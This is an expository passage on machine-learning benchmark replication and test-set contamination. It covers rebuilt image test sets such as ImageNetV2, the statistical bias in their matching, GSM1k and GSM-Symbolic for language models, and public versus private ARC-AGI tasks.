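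Recht and colleagues had no hidden split for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so they made new test sets for both image benchmarks by following the original methods as closely as they could.

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. Its makers paid students to select them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures found by keyword search. Pictures within a class can differ a lot, so Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its keyword and matched the keyword proportions in their new test set, CIFAR-10.1. The most common keyword in the airplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber". One researcher selected about 9,000 candidates, as the students had, and another checked them, as the original researchers had. The final set has 2,000 pictures.

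For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues downloaded 208,145 candidate pictures from the photo site Flickr, mostly from the year after the original collection ended. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 pictures and marked those that showed a named class. At least ten workers judged each picture. The share who marked it is its selection frequency, which roughly measures how clearly the picture shows its class. Every grid included some original ImageNet pictures, so they could estimate selection frequencies for those too. They then drew ten new pictures per class with the same spread of frequencies as the originals and checked the results by hand. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures.

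They finished each set before running any model on it. Every model scored lower on the new pictures than on the old ones, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table lists some of these models, from the best to some of the weakest.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
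| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (32k) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 34 | 34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The drops are large compared with the progress researchers had made. ImageNet competitions used top-5 accuracy, which counts a model as right if the true label is among its five best guesses. On this measure, the best model of 2018 fell from 96% on the original test set to 90% on the rebuilt one, close to the 89% that the winning entry of 2013 had reached on the original.

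The models' ranking hardly changed, however. None of the 34 CIFAR-10 models moved more than four places. PNASNet lost first place on ImageNet, but it had led NASNet by only 0.4 points on the original images, and their scores on the new images were the same to one decimal place.

A straight line describes the relation between old and new accuracy well:

- **CIFAR-10:** new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points
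- **ImageNet:** new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

On ImageNet, the fitted line predicts that a model scoring 60% on the original test set will score 46.4% on the rebuilt one, and that a model scoring 80% will score 68.6%. The gap between the two models therefore grows from 20 points to about 22. The 95% intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet, so both slopes are clearly above 1.

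### Whether overfitting caused the drops

The slopes are the main evidence against adaptive overfitting. Each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than one point on the new one. If later models had improved by fitting the old test images, their gains would have disappeared on new images, and the slope would have been below 1.

Random splits of the old data also suggest that developers had not overfitted to the usual test pictures. Recht and colleagues retrained ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet model, five times, each time holding out a different 50,000 of the training pictures for testing. Its top-5 accuracy was about 92.6% every time, compared with 92.5% on the usual test pictures and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. If developers had overfitted to the usual test pictures, the model should have done worse on the held-out ones. The experiment also shows a limit of random splits, since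 accuracy on one split predicted accuracy on the others almost perfectly but did not predict the drop of about eight points on ImageNetV2.

A slope above 1 can also arise simply because a test is harder. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a small mathematical model, which they do not claim is the true explanation. Each picture has a difficulty and each image classifier has a skill, s. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

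Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, μ rises, σ stays the same, and the quantity inside Φ falls by the same amount for every classifier, so their ranking doesn't change. Their percentages fall by different amounts, because a classifier close to 100% has few pictures near the limit of its skill.

The published CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern closely. On the scale inside Φ, the best model's accuracy fell by 0.45 and the weakest model's by 0.50. A uniform fall of 0.45 would give a slope of about 1.7 between those two models, so the observed slope of 1.69 is mostly an effect of the ceiling on accuracy, not a sign that newer models are more robust. The results still count against overfitting, because the later models did not lose more than the early ones even on this scale. On ImageNet, the same conversion gives a fall of 0.36 for PNASNet and 0.32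 for AlexNet. This slight difference could come from mild overfitting or from a wider spread of difficulty in the new pictures.

Comparisons between models would not reveal overfitting if tuning on the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount. The new scores would all be lower by that amount, and the slope would not change. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling out such overfitting would probably take a true random split.

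### Small differences in how people chose the pictures

Models were 3 to 15 points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 pictures, but the new pictures do not seem harder for people. Recht and colleagues took the roughly 5% of pictures in each set that were hardest for models and asked nine graduate students to label them. The students were on average 0.8 points more accurate on the new pictures. A neural network trained to tell old pictures from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

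On ImageNet, the rule for choosing pictures mattered a great deal. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, with labels checked in the same way:

| How they chose the new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of frequencies as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
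| Ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing the rule for selecting images changed accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the accuracy range across all the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. A test set's publisher could therefore have used correctly labelled images from a single source to report either that ImageNet models generalise badly or that they generalise perfectly.

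The original ImageNet pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment. By that measure, the matched set in the first row of the table looked slightly easier, yet accuracy on it was nearly 12 points lower.

### Matching on a noisy measure

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would select a picture. If 8 out of 10 select it, the true share may still be higher or lower than 80%. Flickr's search results contain many poor pictures, so the true share for a Flickr picture that scores 80% is often lower. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out most poor pictures, so the true share for an ImageNet picture with the same score is more often higher. Matching pictures by their measured share therefore gives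 the new set less clear pictures than ImageNet's.

Engstrom and colleagues worked out the size of this effect in a simplified case. They describe the true selection frequencies, s, with Beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The Flickr candidates follow Beta(α, β) and the ImageNet pictures follow Beta(α + 1, β), which leans towards higher frequencies. With α = β = 2 and n = 10 workers per picture, the calculation goes as follows:

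1. The true frequencies average 0.5 for Flickr and 0.6 for ImageNet.
2. To turn the Flickr distribution into the ImageNet one, a perfectly informed researcher would accept each candidate with a probability proportional to s. A picture that nobody would select would never get in.
3. The actual researcher sees only k, the number of workers out of ten who selected the picture. Matching the observed frequencies means accepting it with a probability proportional to k + 2.
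4. A picture with true frequency s gets 10s selections on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to 10s + 2.
5. The 10s part reproduces the ideal rule. The constant 2 lets in Flickr pictures regardless of quality.
6. Across all candidates, 10s averages 5, so the average acceptance weight is 5 + 2 = 7. The share of the new set that follows the intended distribution is 5/7, or about 71%. The other 29% is distributed like unfiltered Flickr pictures.

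In this example, the new set's true frequencies average 0.57, not 0.6, even though its measured frequencies match ImageNet's exactly. In general, the intended share is n/(n + α + β), where n is the number of workers per picture. With 40 workers, the share would rise to 91%, and it approaches 100% as n grows.

The judgements used for the matching cannot reveal the problem. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, and only new flips would show the difference. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new judgements from 40 workers per picture. The original ImageNet pictures now averaged 85.2% and the ImageNetV2 pictures 80.7%. Both figures were higher than before, probably because they screened their workers more strictly, but the new set's apparent two-point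 advantage had become a deficit of 4.5 points.

The original judgements also contain the bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the workers' judgements per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise in the measure made the new set harder.

To estimate how much of the drop would remain under a fair match, they reweighted the ImageNetV2 pictures so that their selection frequencies followed ImageNet's. Using the uncorrected frequencies from 40 workers reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 workers leave some noise, so they also tried two corrections. The jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, brought the drop to 4.6 points. Fitting a model of the true frequencies brought it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. By that estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points came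 from the way the pictures were matched.

The correction also lowers the ImageNet slope for the models that Engstrom and colleagues tested, from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so the slope is no longer clearly above 1. A slope of 1 still means that progress on the old test carried over in full to the new one, but it doesn't suggest that better models are also less affected by the change of test.

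The remaining 3.6 points may include overfitting that affected all models equally, but they may also have other causes. Some workers select more pictures than others whatever they are shown, which adds noise that the correction ignores. The original pictures also passed two rounds of human judgement, years apart and by slightly different standards, while the new ones passed only the later round. Predictions of a rebuilt test's result are uncertain because even careful builders can be off by ten points without noticing.

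### Rankings across very different pictures

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that model rankings replicate even though accuracies don't, even between similar datasets. Hardt calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of machine-learning benchmarks. On this view, a 12-point drop in accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 matters little, because the benchmark still served its purpose of identifying the better model.

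ImageNetV2 is a mild test of this claim, since it has the same classes and source as ImageNet. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset that resembles ImageNet only in size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 pictures per class. They excluded ImageNet's classes and picked nouns largely unrelated to one another, whereas ImageNet has 147 kinds of dog. They took the pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned web images, and chose those whose captions closely matched the dictionary definition of the class. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to tell ImageNet pictures from ImageNot pictures was right 97% of the time.

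Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet (2012) to recent ones such as EfficientNet V2, from scratch on ImageNot. They set the same tuning limits for each design in advance, because they knew the expected ranking and might otherwise have kept adjusting a model until it matched.

The nine designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies were much lower, from about 40% for AlexNet to 60% for EfficientNet V2, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But EfficientNet V2 was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and across all nine designs, the relative improvements over AlexNet had a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets.

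Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every network, so they compared designs rather than finished models. Their results therefore don't show whether a trained ImageNet model would keep its rank if someone applied it to new kinds of pictures without retraining it. The nine designs are also milestones from a decade of research, and most differ enough in performance that noise would not reorder them. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, most of the best ones had overlapping margins of error.

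LAIONet, a re-creation of ImageNet that keeps its classes, provides evidence on finished models. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) selected images from LAION by their captions alone. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on LAIONet than on ImageNet. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to ImageNet's makers choosing pictures by looking at them, which favours stereotypical examples, whereas a caption reveals little about how typical its picture is. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who reviewed this literature, report that model rankings remained stable on LAIONet despite the large drops. They add that rankings on ImageNet also largely agree between top-1 and top-5 accuracy.

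Agreement is weaker on some other tests. Salaudeen and Hardt cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, who found that model rankings did not fully hold on some smaller and older image datasets, although ImageNet accuracy still correlated strongly with accuracy there. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescores models using new, more careful labels for the same pictures. The old accuracy predicted the new one well among the weaker half of the models, but less well among the best. Several models were more accurate, by the new labels, than ImageNet's original labels. At that point a higher ImageNet score may partly reflect reproducing the labellers' mistakes, and the order of the leading models becomes a poor guide to their relative accuracy.

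### Why reuse did so little harm

Nobody has established why years of reuse caused so little overfitting to the test sets. Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers behave roughly like the Ladder. The other is that the models people try are much less varied than the theory allows. Developers train nearly all of them by similar methods on the same training set, and discard any that fit the training data poorly. Overfitting to the test set requires models whose test scores are misleading in different ways, and there may be few of these among models so similar.

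Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour one reason over the other. They noticed that the CIFAR-10 networks shared many errors, which fits a narrow selection. But the selection need not be very narrow, since Kaggle contestants used many kinds of models on many kinds of data and still hardly overfitted.

ImageNet's many classes may also help, since they slow the attacks that Feldman and colleagues studied. They cannot be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and developers tuned on it at least as heavily.

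### Rankings that depend on the choice of tasks

In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues argue that benchmark rankings are not robust. They recalculated the ranking of 55 models on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark that averages a model's scores on eight tasks, using different selections of those tasks. Six different models came first across the 70 possible selections of four tasks. When they compared the top three or top five models in order, they found almost 60 different rankings.

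This does not directly contradict the ImageNot result. Most of the 55 models were variants of one design, the transformer, with changes such as a different activation function, so many of them probably had similar scores. Nine designs from a decade of rapid progress are much easier to rank consistently. Choosing other tasks also changes what the average measures, whereas ImageNet and ImageNot both test whether a model can name what is in a picture. Still, a buyer usually has to choose between close rivals for a particular mix of tasks, which is more like the SuperGLUE comparison than the ImageNot one.

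Hardt's essay does not extend the claim about rankings to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. Adding weak models to some of these benchmarks can change the order at the top. Suppose a benchmark orders models by their average rank across two tasks. Model A beats Model B on the first task and B beats A on the second, so they tie at 1.5. A weaker Model C is then added, and it places between A and B on the first task and last on the second. A's average stays at 1.5, but B is now third on the first task, which moves its average to 2, so A wins even though neither A nor B has changed.

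Language models also lack the shared training data that ImageNet's competitors had. Those competitors all trained on the same 1.2 million pictures, so a higher score meant a better method. Companies train language models on different collections of web text, and outsiders seldom know what is in them. A weaker model can rank first because its training data happened to include more material like the test. Hardt suggests evening out this advantage by training every model on the same task-specific examples before comparing them.

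## New and reworded tests for language models

A language model's training data may include even the questions that a benchmark's makers held out, perhaps with their answers or several close copies, and outsiders seldom know what the data contains. A random split kept secret from the start would show whether such overlap had inflated a score, but the makers of many popular language benchmarks published every question.

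Researchers have tried several substitutes. Each leaves a different doubt about why a score changed.

| Design | What it can reveal | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| New questions that match the old ones | Whether a score depends on having seen the old questions | The new questions are harder |
| Questions newer than the model | How the model does on questions it cannot have seen | The new questions are harder, or there are too few of them |
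| Old questions with new names, numbers or wording | Whether a score depends on the exact text | The change made the questions harder or ambiguous |
| Deliberate leakage | How much a known amount of exposure raises a score | Real leaks may be smaller or of another kind |

### Matching an old test with new questions

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, including 1,319 for testing. By 2024 the best models scored over 95%, and many researchers suspected leaks. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write a matching set called GSM1k without any help from language models:

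1. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one of the same length. The mix of lengths followed GSM8k's.
2. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. Zhang and colleagues dropped every problem on which the two answers differed. A final audit left 1,375 of the original 2,108.
3. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, which are harder for models. Zhang and colleagues removed problems until the sizes matched as closely as possible, leaving 1,205.

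The researchers then checked whether GSM1k matched GSM8k. People shown four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people given 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, although a group this small would probably miss a difference of 10%. Two models trained on data from before GSM8k also scored about the same on both sets. GPT-2's result is weak evidence, though, because it got fewer than 1% of the problems right on either set.

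The table shows some of the 63 models that Zhang and colleagues tested. They calculated the gaps before rounding the scores. The main prompt included five worked examples from GSM8k's training set, and the alternative prompt used examples from elsewhere.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Gap in points | Gap with alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
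| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

Chance cannot explain the largest gap. Its standard error combines the chance errors of two separate tests:

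√(0.437 × 0.563/1,319 + 0.357 × 0.643/1,205) = 0.0194, or 1.94 points.

Yi-6B-Chat's gap of 8.0 points is therefore 4.1 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 11.8 points. Picking the largest of 63 gaps exaggerates its size a little, but chance alone would produce a gap this extreme in fewer than one in 400 sets of 63. Smaller gaps are less certain. Mixtral-8x7B's gap of 3.5 points is only 1.8 standard errors, which is not significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The paper labels its p-values two-sided, but they match one-sided tests. In two-sided tests, 17 models did significantly worse on GSM1k and two did significantly better, whereas chance alone would produce about three significant differences in total.

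Greater difficulty is also unlikely to explain the lower scores on GSM1k, because a harder test should have lowered the scores of all models of similar ability. Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B scored nearly the same on GSM8k, but only Phi-2 scored clearly lower on GSM1k.

The prompt matters more. With the alternative prompt, DeepSeek-Math's gap changed sign and its GSM8k score rose from 18.7% to 76.0%, probably because the marking program had rejected the format of its earlier answers. Llama 3 8B's gap nearly disappeared. Zhang and colleagues found that the general pattern across model families held under both prompts, with the Phi and Mistral families among the most affected, but one model's gap under one prompt is weak evidence.

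### What the gaps say about memorisation

Language models assign a probability to any piece of text, and usually a higher one to text they have trained on. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how probable the GSM8k test questions were under each model. Models that assigned them higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. (The abstract gives this figure as a squared correlation.)

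The exceptions suggest other causes. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but gave the test questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had used a second model to reward good reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this model leaked information about GSM8k's solutions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8k questions in the training data. Developers can also widen a gap without any leak by training on similar problems or choosing the version of a model that scores best on GSM8k.

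The most capable models had small gaps. Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations: the models' developers filtered the data more carefully, or the models reason well enough not to need memorised answers. They lean towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

A simple calculation supports this reading but also shows that a small gap reveals little about leaks. Suppose a model can solve a share a of the problems unaided and has memorised a share m of the old test, regardless of difficulty. Its old score is a + m(1 − a), so the gap is m(1 − a). For Yi-6B-Chat, a gap of 8 points and an unaided score of 35.7% imply that it memorised about 12% of the test. Memorising the same 12% would have raised GPT-4o's score by only 0.9 points, less than the standard error of its gap.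 The 95% interval for GPT-4o's gap extends to 2.2 points, the gap that memorising about 30% of the test would produce. Its small gap is therefore little evidence that its training data were clean, although its GSM1k score is good evidence that it can do school arithmetic.

The gaps differ so much that the ranking changes. Math-Shepherd led Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points on GSM8k but trailed it by 7.0 on GSM1k.

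### Contests newer than the model

A model cannot have trained on questions written after its release. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) therefore run models on mathematics contests soon after they take place, and their leaderboard flags any model that came out after the contest. They tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, and found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 edition of AIME, an American exam that helps select students for the national olympiad. Leading models still did well on contests from 2025. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% across four of them, but it came out several months after they took place, so contamination can't be ruled out.

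New contests vary widely in difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.0% on BRUMO and 58.1% on CMIMC, two university-run contests from the same year. A drop of this size between an old contest and a new one would therefore not by itself indicate a leak. Human results, where they exist, help in judging difficulty. The top 1% of contestants scored 84.4% on AIME 2025 and 66.8% on HMMT, another of the four contests.

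Contests are also short. The UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026* has 30 problems. A model that answers 90% correctly has a standard error of about 5.5 points, and the difference between its scores on two such contests has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points. The largest gap on GSM1k would fall within that margin. Balunovic and colleagues collect four answers per problem and treat them as independent, which reduces the standard error for one contest to 2.7 points. That figure is too small if a model tends to get the same problems right every time.

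Using recent problems rules out exact copies in the training data, but a new problem can still follow a familiar pattern, which Angulo and colleagues call distributional contamination. Balunovic and colleagues rely on contest organisers to check that problems are original. Even when the problems are new, scores on one type of contest don't necessarily predict scores on another. The best models that Balunovic and colleagues tested scored slightly less than 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, but around 90% on contests that ask only for a final answer.

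### Changing the names and numbers

Changing the numbers in a question makes a memorised answer useless without changing the reasoning required. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8k test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 sets of 100 questions.

Most of the 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested scored lower on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88.0% to 82.1%, but GPT-4o only fell from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers in the questions affected scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

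Critics questioned whether the drops were real. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3.38 points, so their average has a standard error of 3.38/√50 = 0.48 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared it with this average, which makes the 5.9-point drop look like 12 standard errors. But the original questions are also one set of 100. If they were no easier than the other sets, their score would vary by about 3.38 points too, and the original score of 88.0% would be only 1.7 standard deviations above the average.

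In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov allowed for the uncertainty in both scores and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Two of these four results are doubtful because Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same GSM-Symbolic score and standard deviation for the model as for its chat-tuned version, which looks like a copying error. Ivanova and colleagues also found weak evidence that the models declined as a group.

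In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions. They argue that a system that truly understood a question would get every version right, so its answers should not be treated as coin tosses.

The new numbers were also harder. In one template, the original question has a total of 62 toys, while the new versions have totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in addition and estimated the effect for this template. With numbers closer to the original, Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 86.6% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the new versions. This 4.5-point difference is most of the drop Mirzadeh and colleagues observed for that model across all templates. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

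In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Eight models had a significant change in accuracy. The new questions had larger numbers overall, and after adjusting for this, the change remained significant in only four of the eight. In five of the eight, it disappeared under all four alternative prompts. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the calculation, which suggests that the model's arithmetic was weak. These results cover only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

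### Adding a clause that should not matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues made another version, GSM-NoOp, by adding an irrelevant statement to each question. In one question, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". The models whose answers they quote subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on this set. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse on it than on the original questions.

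*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) examined whether the added statements were really irrelevant, in a new experiment on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements for 945 questions. The models' scores fell by about as much as in the original study. However, GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 statements to be irrelevant. One rejected statement was that referees later reclassified three of a player's baskets as two-pointers, which a sensible reader might use to correct the total. On the 117 remaining questions, the models' scores fell by no more than two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

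The filter may have removed the most distracting statements along with the ambiguous ones. Claude Opus 4.6 also checked the statements and often disagreed with the other checker, but the drop disappeared whichever one did the filtering. A sample of 117 questions could miss a drop of a few points, but it would show a drop of 30. For these models at least, most of the drop seems to come from questions whose intended answer was debatable.

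### Rewording the question

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, using the original wording of each question and five paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini. On average, models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of the questions across the six wordings.

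Most models scored lower when the questions were reworded. Lunardi and colleagues repeatedly drew one wording at random for each question, which gave each model a range of scores. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored above the middle half of this range on the original wording, five scored within it, and one scored below it. These counts show the direction of the change more clearly than its size. Random choices of wording nearly average out over so many questions, so even a drop of half a point would put a model's original score outside the middle half.

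The ranking of models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Without ties, a tau of 0.9 means 95% of pairs keep their order. But the models' average scores ranged from 24%, about the level of guessing, to 87%, so most pairs were easy to order. The result doesn't show that the leading models, often only a point or two apart, would keep their places.

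Memorised wording or faulty paraphrases could explain the lower scores. Lunardi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragments, but in HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, models choose the best ending for an unfinished passage. Completing the passage first can change the task. Lunardi and colleagues argue that the paraphrases were sound because models gave more distinct answers as more wordings were added, but that number can't fall when wordings are added, whatever their quality. They plan to have people check the paraphrases.

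They also looked for signs of memorisation by comparing benchmarks of different ages. More models lost accuracy on older benchmarks, as we would expect if test questions had leaked into training data, but the correlation across the six benchmarks was weak and not statistically significant.

### Leaking a test on purpose

All these designs infer exposure to test questions from scores, but researchers who train their own models can control it. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes dozens of models trained on text that included varying numbers of copies of the test questions from MATH, a benchmark of harder mathematics problems. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more from the same number.

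They also measured the models' loss on the test questions, meaning how badly the models predicted the text, and fitted it with the formula

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where C is the computing power used for training and R is the number of copies. E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, while C₀(R) and α(R) describe how quickly the loss approaches that level. E(R) fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316, so a large enough model could reproduce the test almost word for word.

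*Gaperon* (2025) deliberately added complete benchmark test sets to the late stages of training for a family of English and French language models. The models' final scores changed substantially, but the paper considers such intensive leakage unlikely in ordinary training data. Accidental leaks may still be more common than developers expect. The paper found that some filters meant to select high-quality text also increased the share of leaked test questions.

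The two experiments help explain why the few GSM8k questions in Llemma's training data had no visible effect. They don't give a formula for correcting a commercial model's score, because outsiders don't know how many copies of the test questions the model was trained on, or when in training they appeared.

### Giving every model the same preparation

A model can also gain an advantage from training on the test task, which means training on problems like those in the test but not on the test questions themselves. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, Hardt compares this to a weaker student who crams for an exam and beats a better student who didn't. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training, called fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than retraining the models from scratch.

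Suppose Model C scores 70% on a set of legal questions and Model D scores 66%. Their developers then train both on the same 5,000 practice questions, after which C scores 74% and D scores 78%. C may have led at first because it had seen more legal questions. The ranking after equal training is a better guide to how well the models can do with further training, so a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own legal work should prefer D. But it is a worse guide to how they perform now, so someone who wants to use a model as it comes should still prefer C.

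The method requires access to fine-tuning, which the owners of commercial models may not offer. Its results can also be unpredictable if the test has leaked. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, later fine-tuning improved the scores of models that had seen few copies of the test and lowered the scores of those that had seen many. Two models given the same practice examples could therefore swap ranks because one had partly lost its memorised answers, even if neither had become better at the task than the other.

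## ARC-AGI: three ways to separate public and private tasks

ARC-AGI is a series of reasoning benchmarks whose puzzles people can solve without special training. François Chollet published the first version in 2019. ARC Prize, which he later co-founded, released the second in March 2025 and the third in March 2026. Every version has public and private tasks, but the intended relationship between them changed. The makers meant the two sets in ARC-AGI-1 to be equally hard but didn't check. For ARC-AGI-2, they tested the tasks on people and matched the sets for difficulty. For ARC-AGI-3, they deliberately made the private tasks different from the public ones. The tasks and the models also changed between versions, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment.

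In the first two versions, a task consists of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples, usually two to five, each with an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one ARC-AGI-2 task, the rule is to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into a hole of the same shape. ARC Prize designs the tasks to need only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, with no language or specialist knowledge. Each task has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one helps little with the others.

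### ARC-AGI-1: equal by intention

ARC-AGI-1 had 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 private ones. In mid-2024, ARC Prize added 100 semi-private tasks for testing commercial models. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compares five systems on the public evaluation tasks and the semi-private ones. Ryan Greenblatt's system had GPT-4o write and refine many Python programs for each task and submitted the most promising. Icecuber, which won the 2020 competition, is a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The other three are language models with minimal prompting. The standard errors in the table are based on the sizes of the two sets.

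| System | Public (400 tasks) | Semi-private (100 tasks) | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 | 5.5 |
| icecuber | 39% | 17% | 22 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | 7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Only icecuber's gap clearly exceeds chance, at almost five standard errors. Each of the three language models lost at least a third of its public score, but none of their gaps reaches two standard errors. Because the three models answered the same tasks, averaging their gaps removes less noise than it would if they had answered different ones. The average gap of 4.8 points is 2.7 standard errors if the models' mistakes are unrelated, but only 1.6 if their scores rise and fall together.

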